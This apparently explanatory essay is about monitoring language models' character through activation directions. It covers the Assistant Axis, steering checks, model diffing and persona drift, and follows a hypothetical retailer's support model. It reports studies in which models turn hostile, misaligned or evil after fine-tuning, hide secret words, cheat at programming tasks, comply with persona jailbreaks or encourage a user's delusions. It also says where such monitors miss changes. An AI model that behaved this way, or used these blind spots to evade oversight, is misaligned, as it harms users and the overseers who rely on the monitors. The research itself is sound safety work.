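A hostility direction is of little use for detecting that fine-tuning has made the retailer's model mystical or melodramatic. Someone would have to anticipate those traits and extract directions for them too. Lu and colleagues built a more general measure, the Assistant Axis, which tracks how close a model is to its default assistant persona.

The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and had another language model write five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, producing 1,200 answers (rollouts) per role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role with at least ten suitable answers, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of those answers to get a vector.

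They also collected 1,200 default answers to the same questions. Some came from prompts that told the model to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself", and the others had no system prompt. If $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the mean activation over these answers and $\bar{h}_r$ is the vector for role $r$ when the model plays it fully, then the axis is

$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

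where $R$ is the number of such vectors. Lu and colleagues checked this against the result of principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The default persona lay near one extreme of the leading direction among the role vectors, with analysts and reviewers, while bards and ghosts were at the other. At the middle layer of all three models, the cosine between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 (identical directions would score 1). The two calculations therefore found roughly the same thing, although the researchers recommend the subtraction because the leading direction might be something else in another model.

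A high projection on the Assistant Axis means that the model is close to its default persona, so a fall in the projection is a warning sign. Lu and colleagues used such falls to track models drifting out of character in long conversations. A fall does not show which character the model has taken on. In their experiments, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon was more likely to give harmful answers afterwards. The axis could also miss a change in the retailer's model if it became curt with customers while remaining recognisably an assistant.

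What counts as normal on the axis also depends on which checkpoint supplied the default answers. If the engineers built the axis from the new checkpoint and the weekend's fine-tuning had made the model's default persona hostile, hostile replies would count as normal. They need to build the axis from last week's checkpoint to see whether the default has moved.

### Steering as a check

A direction can separate hostile answers from polite ones without having anything to do with hostility. If the hostile answers in the extraction set were shorter, for example, the direction might mostly track length. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. While the model writes, the engineers make this change at the chosen layer:

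$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more hostile and a negative one less so. In Lambert's illustration with a direction for evil, a model gives slightly less ethical advice at $\alpha = 0.5$, suggests manipulation at 1.5 and writes extreme and harmful content at 2.5. Lu and colleagues tested the Assistant Axis by steering models away from its assistant end. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its own. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

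Steering a model hard in any direction can damage its output, so a change in behaviour is not enough to show that a direction represents a trait. Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B towards seven traits and their opposites while it answered school exam questions. Steering towards any of the seven opposites, including "factual" and "serious", lowered the quality of its answers. The failures they describe include invented evidence and internal contradictions, which suggest damaged output more than a new character. The engineers therefore need to score the trait itself and compare the result with steering of the same strength in a random direction.

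It is hard to push different models by the same amount, for the same reason that their raw readings can't be compared directly. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed coefficient and the raw difference of means, larger models in the Qwen3 family seemed easier to steer, as if steerability emerged with scale. But the same coefficient moved different models by quite different fractions of their activations' length. When the researchers set the push as a fraction of that length and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, steering still worked at every model size but showed no significant trend with size. Changing how they measured the effect also removed the trend, so the units were only part of the problem. Wu and Henriksson used a coefficient of 2.0 for all their models and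 found no significant effect on the answers of Qwen3-32B. That model may be harder to steer, or the push may have been weaker relative to its activations.

Even a well-controlled steering result doesn't show that the direction is good for monitoring. Sadeghi and Becker tested the two uses separately, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

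where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma_W$ records how activations vary among examples of the same class. A large $\lambda$ gives almost exactly the difference of means, and a smaller one corrects for that variation. The corrected directions were better for reading. The best of them ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best direction for reading had only 21% to 64% as much effect on the models' answers as the difference of means did, with the same side effects on unrelated text.

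Suppose that both numbers in the two-number model also rise with the length of the reply, so that within each class each number has a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.9. A random hostile reply then has a higher first number than a random polite one about 76% of the time. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first cancels most of the effect of length and raises this to about 95%. The better direction for reading is therefore $(1, -0.9)$, even though the second number has the same average in both classes. But adding that direction to the activations would change the second number almost as much as the first, so it could alter the replies' length as well as their hostility.

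A trait direction is usually computed as a difference of means, and its layer is usually chosen by testing how well it steers the model, so the standard procedure favours steering over detection. The gap between directions that steer well and directions that detect well may be smaller for hostility than for truthfulness and sentiment, which are not character traits. The engineers could check by computing both kinds of direction from the answers they already have.

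Steering also shows only what happens when someone adds the direction from outside. Researchers can test whether a model relies on a direction in ordinary use by removing it and checking whether the behaviour changes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) did this for a model's tendency to give in to users. A direction with a probe score of 0.632 was statistically significant, but removing it had no effect on behaviour, nor did removing one that scored 0.710. When a direction that scored 0.778 was removed, the rate at which the model switched its answers fell by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold, but they show that a model can carry information about a trait along a direction without using that direction to produce the behaviour.

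Failed steering is also weak evidence against a direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found concepts that were present in a model's activations but could not be influenced by steering with a difference of means. Steering may also fail because the trait is already near its maximum. In both models that Zeng and colleagues studied, traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as being collaborative and goal-oriented, were already so strong that steering raised their scores by less than 4 points out of 100 on average. Similarly, a support model that is already as polite as it can be would barely respond to steering with a politeness direction, but a fall along that direction might still reveal a real change.

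Successful steering can also affect more than the named trait. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a sycophancy direction overlapped almost equally with flattering agreement and with agreement about facts. The retailer's engineers therefore have to test directly whether their hostility direction works as a monitor. They could have people score several hundred real support replies that were not used in the extraction, then check separately for each checkpoint whether the hostile ones get higher readings.

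## Comparing two versions of a model under a neutral prompt

Suppose the retailer's engineers have a hostility direction that ranks real support replies in roughly the right order. They can check whether the weekend's fine-tuning changed the model's character by giving last week's and this week's checkpoints the same neutral prompts and comparing their hostility readings.

### The steps of the test

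1. Fix the measurement. The engineers take the direction from last week's checkpoint and choose the layer, token position and baseline before looking at the new one. If they tried every layer afterwards and kept the one with the largest gap, they could find a gap after a harmless update.
2. Write the neutral prompts, say 100 routine questions about delivery times and table sizes. The engineers leave out the manager's instructions and the angry customers, and check that both checkpoints receive identical tokens.
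3. Run both checkpoints over the prompts without generating anything, and compare the readings at the last prompt token.
4. Let each checkpoint write several replies to every question, and compare the readings averaged over the replies.
5. Have people or an automatic judge score the replies for hostility without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

The comparison on prompt tokens is the cleanest, but the model hasn't written any rude replies at that point, so the engineers need to compare the replies too. Even with both comparisons, the test can miss a weight-level shift that appears only under certain conditions.

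### What a prompt-token difference means

Write $h_0(x_i)$ and $h_1(x_i)$ for the old and new checkpoints' activations at the last token of prompt $x_i$. The difference in their readings is

$$d_i = \hat{v}^{\top}\,[\,h_1(x_i) - h_0(x_i)\,]$$

Because the tokens are the same, any difference beyond rounding error must come from the weights, unless someone is editing the activations. If $d_i$ averages 0.3 over the 100 prompts and the old checkpoint's readings at this position have a standard deviation of 0.5, the fine-tune has raised the average reading by 0.6 standard deviations.

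This doesn't mean that the model has become more hostile. Almost any fine-tune shifts the activations, and almost any shift has some component along the hostility direction, so learning to talk about refunds might raise the reading by itself. A significance test can't identify the cause, because even a small shift will pass if it is similar on every prompt.

A control fine-tune is more informative. The engineers could retrain last week's checkpoint on the same transcripts, with the rude replies rewritten politely. If this raises the reading by 0.25, most of the original rise of 0.3 did not come from the rudeness. If it raises the reading by only 0.02, the rude replies probably caused the original rise.

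Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, used a control of this kind. Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and ran each model on the same 115 prompts before and after fine-tuning. At the last prompt token, one direction separated the original activations from the fine-tuned ones with 99.6% accuracy. Syed had computed that direction from the difference between the same two sets of activations, which makes the accuracy less impressive. The result shows that fine-tuning shifted the activations in much the same way on every prompt, but not that it shifted them towards misalignment.

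For one of the four models, Syed also ran an otherwise identical fine-tune on secure code. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level, and the measured effect was 0.0. This suggests that the insecure content of the data caused the original movement. But the control needs repeating, because an effect of zero is odd when training on secure code should also move the activations at least slightly.

Syed's direction did affect behaviour when used for steering. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced the number of replies with unwanted code by 21 to 51 out of 115, and subtracting the control directions had a much smaller effect in three of the four models. However, adding Syed's direction to the original models raised the count from 4 to 14 in one case and left it at 4 in the others. Unwanted code in an answer to an ordinary question is also more a nuisance than a sign of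 malice.

It helps to know how far a fine-tune has moved the activations overall. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measure this with

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert N(h_1) - N(h_0) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert N(h_0) - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

where $N$ rescales every activation to the same length and $\bar{a}$ is the original model's average over neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means that the fine-tune moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from one another. A rise along the hostility direction is more telling when the overall shift is small, because there is less other movement that could have produced it.

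The engineers can also take readings before the customer's question begins. In a language model, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so readings at the tokens of the template and system prompt are the same whichever questions the engineers pick.

These early positions were the most useful ones for Blasi Núñez and colleagues. They used a pair of networks, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave the first network the difference in activations between two checkpoints, one of which was a fine-tune that concealed a secret word. For most of the fine-tunes, the description revealed the word. The method did less well on emergent misalignment, where the best existing methods beat it. The retailer could easily add a reading before the question, but that reading would miss hostility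 that only appears after a complaint.

### Splitting a difference between replies

Suppose the average reading is 2.1 for the new checkpoint's replies and 1.2 for the old one's. Part of the gap may come from the new replies being ruder, which would also give them a higher reading in the old checkpoint. The rest may come from the new checkpoint processing the same words differently.

The engineers can separate the two parts by having the old checkpoint read the new checkpoint's replies. Let $a_0(x,y)$ be the old checkpoint's average activation over a reply $y$ to question $x$, and $a_1(x,y)$ the new one's. Let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the replies that each of them wrote. Adding and subtracting $a_0(x,y_1)$ gives

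$$a_1(x,y_1) - a_0(x,y_0) = \underbrace{[\,a_0(x,y_1) - a_0(x,y_0)\,]}_{\text{changed text}} + \underbrace{[\,a_1(x,y_1) - a_0(x,y_1)\,]}_{\text{changed processing}}$$

The first bracket compares two texts with the weights fixed, and the second compares two sets of weights with the text fixed. The two brackets still add up to the total difference after averaging over questions and projecting onto the hostility direction. The old checkpoint processes both sets of replies with its weights unchanged. If the new replies have an average projection of 1.8 under the old checkpoint, then 0.6 of the gap comes from changed text and 0.3 from changed processing.

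Both parts belong to the weight-level shift, because the two checkpoints answered the same prompts and only the weights could have made the new replies ruder. The engineers can confirm the changed-text part by reading the replies, but they can see the changed-processing part only in the activations.

The split also depends on the order, as it did with prompts and weights. The engineers could instead have the new checkpoint read the old replies. If it scores them at 1.5, it adds 0.3 to both sets of replies, which suggests a constant offset. If it scores them at 1.2, as the old checkpoint does, it processes only its own ruder text differently. Once the replies exist, running all four combinations of reader and text takes little extra compute. At the last prompt token there is no reply yet, so the whole difference comes from changed processing.

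### An advice model with two readers

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to models that give personal advice. The researchers began with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, and tested it on 1,652 situations drawn largely from online communities. They trained one version to imitate replies that people had written, much as the retailer did with its staff transcripts. For another version, called Ref-SFT, they had the model write several candidate replies, some with guidance derived from the human reply. They then trained it on the candidate whose approach was closest to the human's, so that it would learn when to comfort or challenge someone without copying the wording.

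With the original Instruct model as the frozen reader, the imitation model's replies scored 2.4 standard deviations higher than Instruct's own on the "impolite" direction, 2.1 higher on "apathetic", 1.6 on "humorous" and 1.5 on "evil". The models trained on reference-guided replies or by reinforcement learning stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of Instruct on all seven traits.

These figures describe the text, since a frozen reader produced them. A rise of 2.4 means that the imitation model's replies score as far ruder than Instruct's own when Instruct reads them. It doesn't directly measure how the imitation model processes anything. The impolite reading seems to track something real, since it ranked a random contemptuous reply above a random other reply 98% of the time. In a blinded study with 178 participants, raters also judged the human-imitating models' replies more harmful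 than Instruct's by over a point on a seven-point scale. The "evil" figure is harder to take literally, because people on forums write more bluntly than a chat assistant, and Kumar and colleagues caution that a direction's name describes how they built it and is not a diagnosis.

People may find a model's replies harmful even when its readings are small. One model that combined reference-guided training with reinforcement learning stayed within the 0.3 band, but raters in a second study judged its replies slightly more harmful than Instruct's, by 0.21 points.

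Ref-SFT has two figures on the Assistant Axis, -0.06 and -0.63 standard deviations. The first, from the frozen reader, is the changed-text part of the equation above. When Instruct reads Ref-SFT's replies, they are almost as close to the default assistant persona as Instruct's own replies. The second, from what the researchers call the checkpoint reader, is the changed-processing part. It compares Ref-SFT reading its own replies with Instruct reading the same text. If both figures use the same unit, the total fall is 0.69, and about nine-tenths of it comes from changed processing.

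So Ref-SFT can still write like the default assistant while its activations have moved away from the assistant end of the axis. Its character may have changed in a way that its replies don't yet show. Or its character may be the same but encoded differently, since training can alter what a direction means. The two figures are consistent with either explanation. A claim that a fine-tuned model "stayed close to the assistant" therefore means little unless it specifies which model's activations were measured.

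Kumar and colleagues also compared the changed-processing part with the effect of a prompt. They ran Instruct on a fixed reply with and without labels in the prompt describing the human's approach, and recorded the difference in its activations. The cosine between this difference and the changed-processing part was 0.39 for Ref-SFT, 0.00 for a version trained only to improve the quality of its advice, and -0.08 for one trained on candidates written without guidance. Training on guided replies thus appears to have moved the model partly in the direction that the guidance moves it.

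Their results also give a reason to measure activations beyond the last prompt token. They trained a probe on each checkpoint's activations at that token to predict whether a situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help. The probes' accuracy, averaged over the three categories, was between 62% and 68% for all eight checkpoints, while the share of replies that matched the right category ranged from 23% to 45%. Each checkpoint had its own probe, so this doesn't show that the activations stayed the same. But the checkpoints differed much more in how often their replies fit the situation than in how well a probe could predict the right category from the prompt.

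### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing compares the internals of two checkpoints to find what training changed. Researchers can start without choosing a trait to look for, such as hostility. In an early example from 2025, Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" latent.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large list:

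$$h \approx b + \sum_{k} f_k\, d_k$$

The vector $b$ is a constant and each $d_k$ is a fixed direction. A latent is one entry in the list, and $f_k$ is how active it is. The list had 2.1 million latents, of which at most 64 could be active at any token. They trained the autoencoder on the base model's activations as it processed ordinary text, then used it on the chat version of GPT‑4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

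The researchers ran both checkpoints on 44 prompts, averaged each latent's activity over all tokens outside the system message, and subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it. They then steered with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT‑4o's activations made it give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. In both cases, the researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

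The steering step was essential because the toxic persona latent came only tenth when the researchers ranked latents by how much their activity had risen. None of the nine above it made the final ten. Choosing the latent with the largest increase would have meant choosing one with less control over the behaviour. This is another reason for the retailer's engineers not to treat the size of a rise as a measure of how much the character has changed.

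The 44 prompts were also not quite neutral. They didn't ask the model to misbehave, but questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world give it many opportunities to do so. A question about table sizes gives it fewer, so the same latent's activation might rise less on the retailer's prompts.

The best evidence that such a reading can give early warning is the rise at 5% bad data, when the behavioural score was still zero. Wang and colleagues found a second case in the model they had trained to cheat at programming tasks. That model had also scored zero, but the toxic persona latent was noticeably more active in it than in a comparison model. The model misbehaved on other tests, which suggests that this wasn't a false alarm. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 with the largest increases when the search was repeated with only the fine-tuning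 data instead of the 44 prompts, although by then the researchers already knew which latents to look for.

In an experiment closer to the retailer's situation, they fine-tuned GPT‑4o on answers and code written by people. Some versions gave both incoherent and misaligned replies, even though the toxic persona latent was not very active. The researchers think this was a different effect from emergent misalignment, since the misaligned replies came mainly from models that also produced garbled text. Having GPT‑4o lightly rewrite the human answers before training reduced both problems. The retailer also trained on human writing, so a normal toxic persona reading wouldn't show that the new checkpoint was safe to use.

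### Traces on unrelated text

If a fine-tune shifts a model's activations on all inputs, the shift should appear even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using their Activation Difference Lens. They ran the original and fine-tuned checkpoints on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions, which gave one difference vector per position.

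To interpret these vectors, they inserted each one into a model's activations and recorded which words the model was then most likely to produce. They also steered the fine-tuned model with each vector. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with text resembling a baking manual.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models: 20 trained on false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six that hid a secret word and one that had acquired a love of cats. An AI agent that saw the results and could put five questions to both checkpoints identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

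This is strong evidence that a neutral input can reveal a weight-level shift, at least in models like these, but weaker evidence that it can reveal a character trait. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the favoured words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which reflect the subject of the training data but not what was wrong with it. Before it asked any questions, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

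### Why narrow fine-tunes flatter the test

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. One can write the new checkpoint's activations as

$$h_1(x) = h_0(x) + b + g(x)$$

where $b$ is the same for every input and $g(x)$ depends on the input and averages to zero over ordinary text. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking helps the model predict all of them. Training has no reason to confine the push to baking questions, because it never sees anything else. The push therefore turns up in $b$, and $b$ is exactly what remains after averaging over neutral text.

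To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference vector with the original model's value. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift along that vector had been interfering with those predictions. The third became slightly worse, but replacing components along other directions also disrupted it.

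Mixing ordinary text into the training data penalizes a constant push, because the push then worsens some predictions. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim. In one of the models, the trace vanished at the one-to-ten ratio, but that model had also learned the false facts less well. In the other two, the trace faded but most of the learning remained. Training similar to ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

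Some of the trace may remain even when this method doesn't find it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two checkpoints by the scores they give to possible next tokens, rather than by their activations. It found more words related to the fine-tuning than the Activation Difference Lens did at every tested mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

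Researchers mostly test detection methods on narrow fine-tunes, because these are easy to make and their creators know what the model learned. A neutral-prompt test that works on them may do much worse on a commercial update that mixes many kinds of data. If hostility does not rise under a neutral prompt after such an update, that is only weak evidence that the update did not change the weights in that respect.

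The retailer's fine-tune is an intermediate case. All the transcripts are about customer support, so the new checkpoint may well have a constant push towards refunds and order numbers. But only some of the staff were rude, so a constant push towards rudeness would have helped to predict only some of the replies. Neutral prompts could therefore reveal much of the shift towards furniture support but very little of any shift towards hostility.

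### Response length

Rude and polite training replies may also differ in ways unrelated to character. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *An Emergent Mirage* when they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned, and about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign it. The model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

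The researchers then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid cure disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again, so what had looked like a lasting change of character was largely an effect of answer length. Wang and colleagues had also reported that about 120 examples of secure code realigned a misaligned GPT‑4o. They used different data and a different model, so length may not explain their result, but that result needs the same check.

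Rao and colleagues also looked for internal signs of misalignment and found little that was stable. An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weights being trained. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and later rounds of training produced many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. This weakens the case for treating the turn as a sign of misalignment, but it doesn't contradict the toxic persona result, because they tracked weight changes and the size of training updates in one model and did not project activations onto a trait direction.

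Reply length can also distort a trait reading. In the advice study, readings changed during a reply: those related to pushing back were generally higher near the start, and optimism was higher later. Suppose the hostility reading is 2 for the first 50 tokens of any support reply and 1 for the rest. A 300-token reply then averages about 1.17, and a 100-token reply averages 1.5. If the retailer's staff wrote short replies and the new checkpoint learned to do the same, its average would rise by a third of a point with no change in tone. A frozen reader would show that the rise came from changed text, which is true but has nothing to do with hostility.

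The engineers can avoid this by comparing only the first 50 tokens of each reply. Learned brevity could also affect the last-prompt-token reading, even though that reading involves no reply, because a model that has learned to answer briefly may already differ at that point and the hostility direction may partly track brevity. The control fine-tune can address both problems if the engineers keep each polite rewrite the same length as the rude reply it replaces.

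## Trait shifts that a conversation causes while the weights stay fixed

The retailer's model could have become hostile because of the manager's instructions, the customer's swearing, or its own first rude reply, without any change to its weights. All three were part of the text the model was continuing, and attention draws on all of that text when the model begins its next reply.

A high reading at that point needn't reflect a lasting state. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions tracked the emotion relevant to the text at the current token, and did not persistently track the emotional state of the assistant or anyone else. The model could still recover an earlier emotion by attending to earlier tokens. If hostility works the same way,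 it carries over from one message to the next in the retailer's model only through the transcript.

### The context-removal test

To measure what the conversation contributed, the engineers remove or replace part of the context, rerun the same checkpoint, and check whether the trait reading returns to baseline. The baseline must be last week's neutral-prompt reading from the earlier checkpoint. If they used the new checkpoint's own neutral-prompt reading, replacing the whole conversation with a neutral prompt would always return the reading to baseline, even if the fine-tune had made the model hostile in every context. They learn more by removing the suspect parts one at a time than by replacing the whole conversation.

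Suppose last week's checkpoint has an average trait reading of 1.2 at the last prompt token, and the new checkpoint has a reading of 2.5 there just before it snaps at the customer. The reading falls to 1.9 without the manager's instructions, to 1.7 with the instructions kept but the swearing rewritten as calm complaint, and to 1.3 with both changes. Together, the changes remove nearly all of the rise. The fine-tune could still have contributed, because last week's checkpoint might have stayed at 1.4 in the same conversation. The engineers therefore have to run the conversation on that checkpoint too.

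Edits to the context can easily remove less than intended. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent on the chat service Discord that had lost the part of its prompt tying it to a persona called Paul. The paper treats this as a natural experiment because the conversation still represented Paul. When a user greeted the agent, it treated Paul as a third party. Similarly, if the engineers delete only the manager's instructions, the rude replies those instructions produced stay in the transcript, so the engineers should also try rewriting the replies.

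Deleting text also shortens the context, which may itself affect the reading. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the text instead. They collected 57 long sessions of people working with AI agents, mostly on software. At various points they copied a session, added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy after the answer. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the usual assistant manner.

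Of the 23 models given one session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler. On factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real one, so the cause was this kind of content rather than one particular history. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted.

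These scores describe replies, not activations, and they depend on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 across all the sessions, five judges gave average gaps from -0.116 to +0.166, so they disagreed even about whether the gap was positive or negative. The ranking of models varied less between judges.

Ding and colleagues also looked at compaction, in which software replaces earlier conversation with a summary to save space. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only -0.03, so a summary doesn't count as removing the context. Adding a reminder doesn't count either, because it may only mask the cause. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored most models' assistant manner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that reminders slowed the loss of an assigned persona without stopping it.

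### Drift over a conversation

Lu and colleagues tracked the Assistant Axis reading, which falls as a model leaves its default persona, during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played a user with a backstory and a topic, and the model under test had no system prompt. All three tested models drifted only slightly in coding and writing help, but their readings ended much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

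The researchers then converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict the reading on the next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reading but only 10% of the variance in its change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the reading high. It fell when users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked it to write in a particular author's voice or expressed distress.

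Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most on the latest message and less on its previous position. This suggests that a model that has drifted from its default will return to it if the user changes the subject.

The two $R^2$ figures can't settle this. A model with no momentum at all could produce the low one. Suppose the reading on turn $t$ is $r_t = f(u_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where $u_t$ is the latest message and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise. The change in the reading is then

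$$r_t - r_{t-1} = f(u_t) - f(u_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

and the latest message reveals only part of that. Let $s$ be the share of variance in the reading that the message explains, and $\rho$ the correlation between $f(u_t)$ and $f(u_{t-1})$. If the relationship between them is linear, the message explains this share of the variance in the change:

$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{s(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-\rho s)}$$

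With $s = 0.65$ and unrelated messages, this is about 0.33. If users tend to stay on a subject, so that $\rho = 0.56$, it falls to 0.10.

The high figure doesn't rule out momentum either. A distressed user's next message is likely to be distressed too, partly because of how the model just replied, so the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation. A better test is to ask the model the same question after different conversations.

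Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a replayed conversation in which an AI discusses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma's accuracy on yes/no questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, but on general science questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. On the chakra questions, a factuality probe also reversed, placing false answers on the factual side. The questions were the same each time, so the conversation must have caused the change, at least on questions related to it.

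Gemma had not written the chakra conversation, but on another topic Lampinen and colleagues got similar results whether they replayed a transcript or let Gemma write its own side. The retailer's engineers can therefore reasonably replay the refund conversation into either checkpoint, even if it includes replies that checkpoint didn't write.

A conversation can also reverse a shift. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the first message told Qwen 3 32B to act as a broker of inside information. The reading dropped, then returned to the assistant's range after several requests for ordinary explanations, although the role request was still in the context. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns, whereas it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests. So if the engineers end the refund conversation with a question about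 table sizes, they may get a normal reading from a context that could still produce hostility.

The same problem may explain why Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding while Ding and colleagues found a shift after coding sessions, even in the same Qwen model. Lu and colleagues measured the model while it answered coding requests, which tend to keep it near its default, whereas Ding and colleagues asked it about something else after the sessions. Ding and colleagues also used real sessions, which were far longer.

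### From a low reading to a harmful reply

Lu and colleagues tested whether the reading on one turn predicts harm on the next. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 questions to make 2,750 first turns, and followed each with 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The role itself explained some of the rest, which is why an angel and a demon at the same distance from that end behaved differently.

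Replies that began near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones, so in this test a normal reading was more informative than a low one.

To see whether the position on the axis affects behaviour, the researchers set a floor under the reading. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ as the floor, they changed each activation to

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v^{\top}h - \tau,\; 0)$$

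This leaves the activation unchanged when its reading is above $\tau$ and otherwise raises the reading to $\tau$. It cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability tests. The researchers also replayed a conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about a conscious AI. With the intervention, Qwen hedged in response to the same user messages. Since the subject hadn't changed, the subject alone did not cause the low reading.

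Ding and colleagues had less success when they steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end after a coding session. The reading recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. They didn't check whether the steering had damaged the model's fluency, and they steered at one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues found that they had to intervene at several layers at once. Differences in method may explain the conflicting results. Still, the retailer's engineers should score the replies after removing a context, because the reading could return to baseline even if the behaviour has not.

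### Forecasting the effect of a system prompt

If a prompt can change a trait reading before the model writes anything, the manager could check new instructions for hostility before using them. *Neural Transparency* presents an interface for such checks. It projects the activation at the last token of a system prompt onto eight trait directions and charts the results.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had another model write prompts asking for each trait at five levels, with five prompts per level. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the readings for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. It explained 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

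These figures show that the readings follow what a prompt asks for, but not that the chatbot then behaves that way, because the researchers didn't compare the readings with its replies. The researchers also chose the layer with the best average fit on this kind of prompt, which inflates the reported fit. Shorter prompts gave stronger readings for equivalent content, so the manager could lower a hostility forecast just by making the prompt longer.

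Eighty people then used the tool to design a chatbot for emotional support. Some saw the forecasts before a ten-minute chat and the others did not. The two groups revised their prompts about equally often, produced similar personalities and felt equally able to predict unintended behaviour. Those who saw the forecasts trusted their chatbot more afterwards (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). This difference could be chance, because it was one of ten questionnaire comparisons and had $p = 0.042$. If it is real, it is a little worrying, because the extra trust came without any measured gain in prediction.

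Participants' guesses differed from the readings on 11 of 15 traits. *Neural Transparency* takes this as evidence that people misjudge their chatbots, but without scored replies it is hard to tell whether the people or the readings were wrong. One participant who had asked for honesty saw that the chart rated it low, and the chatbot then told them something false.

### Bad examples in the prompt

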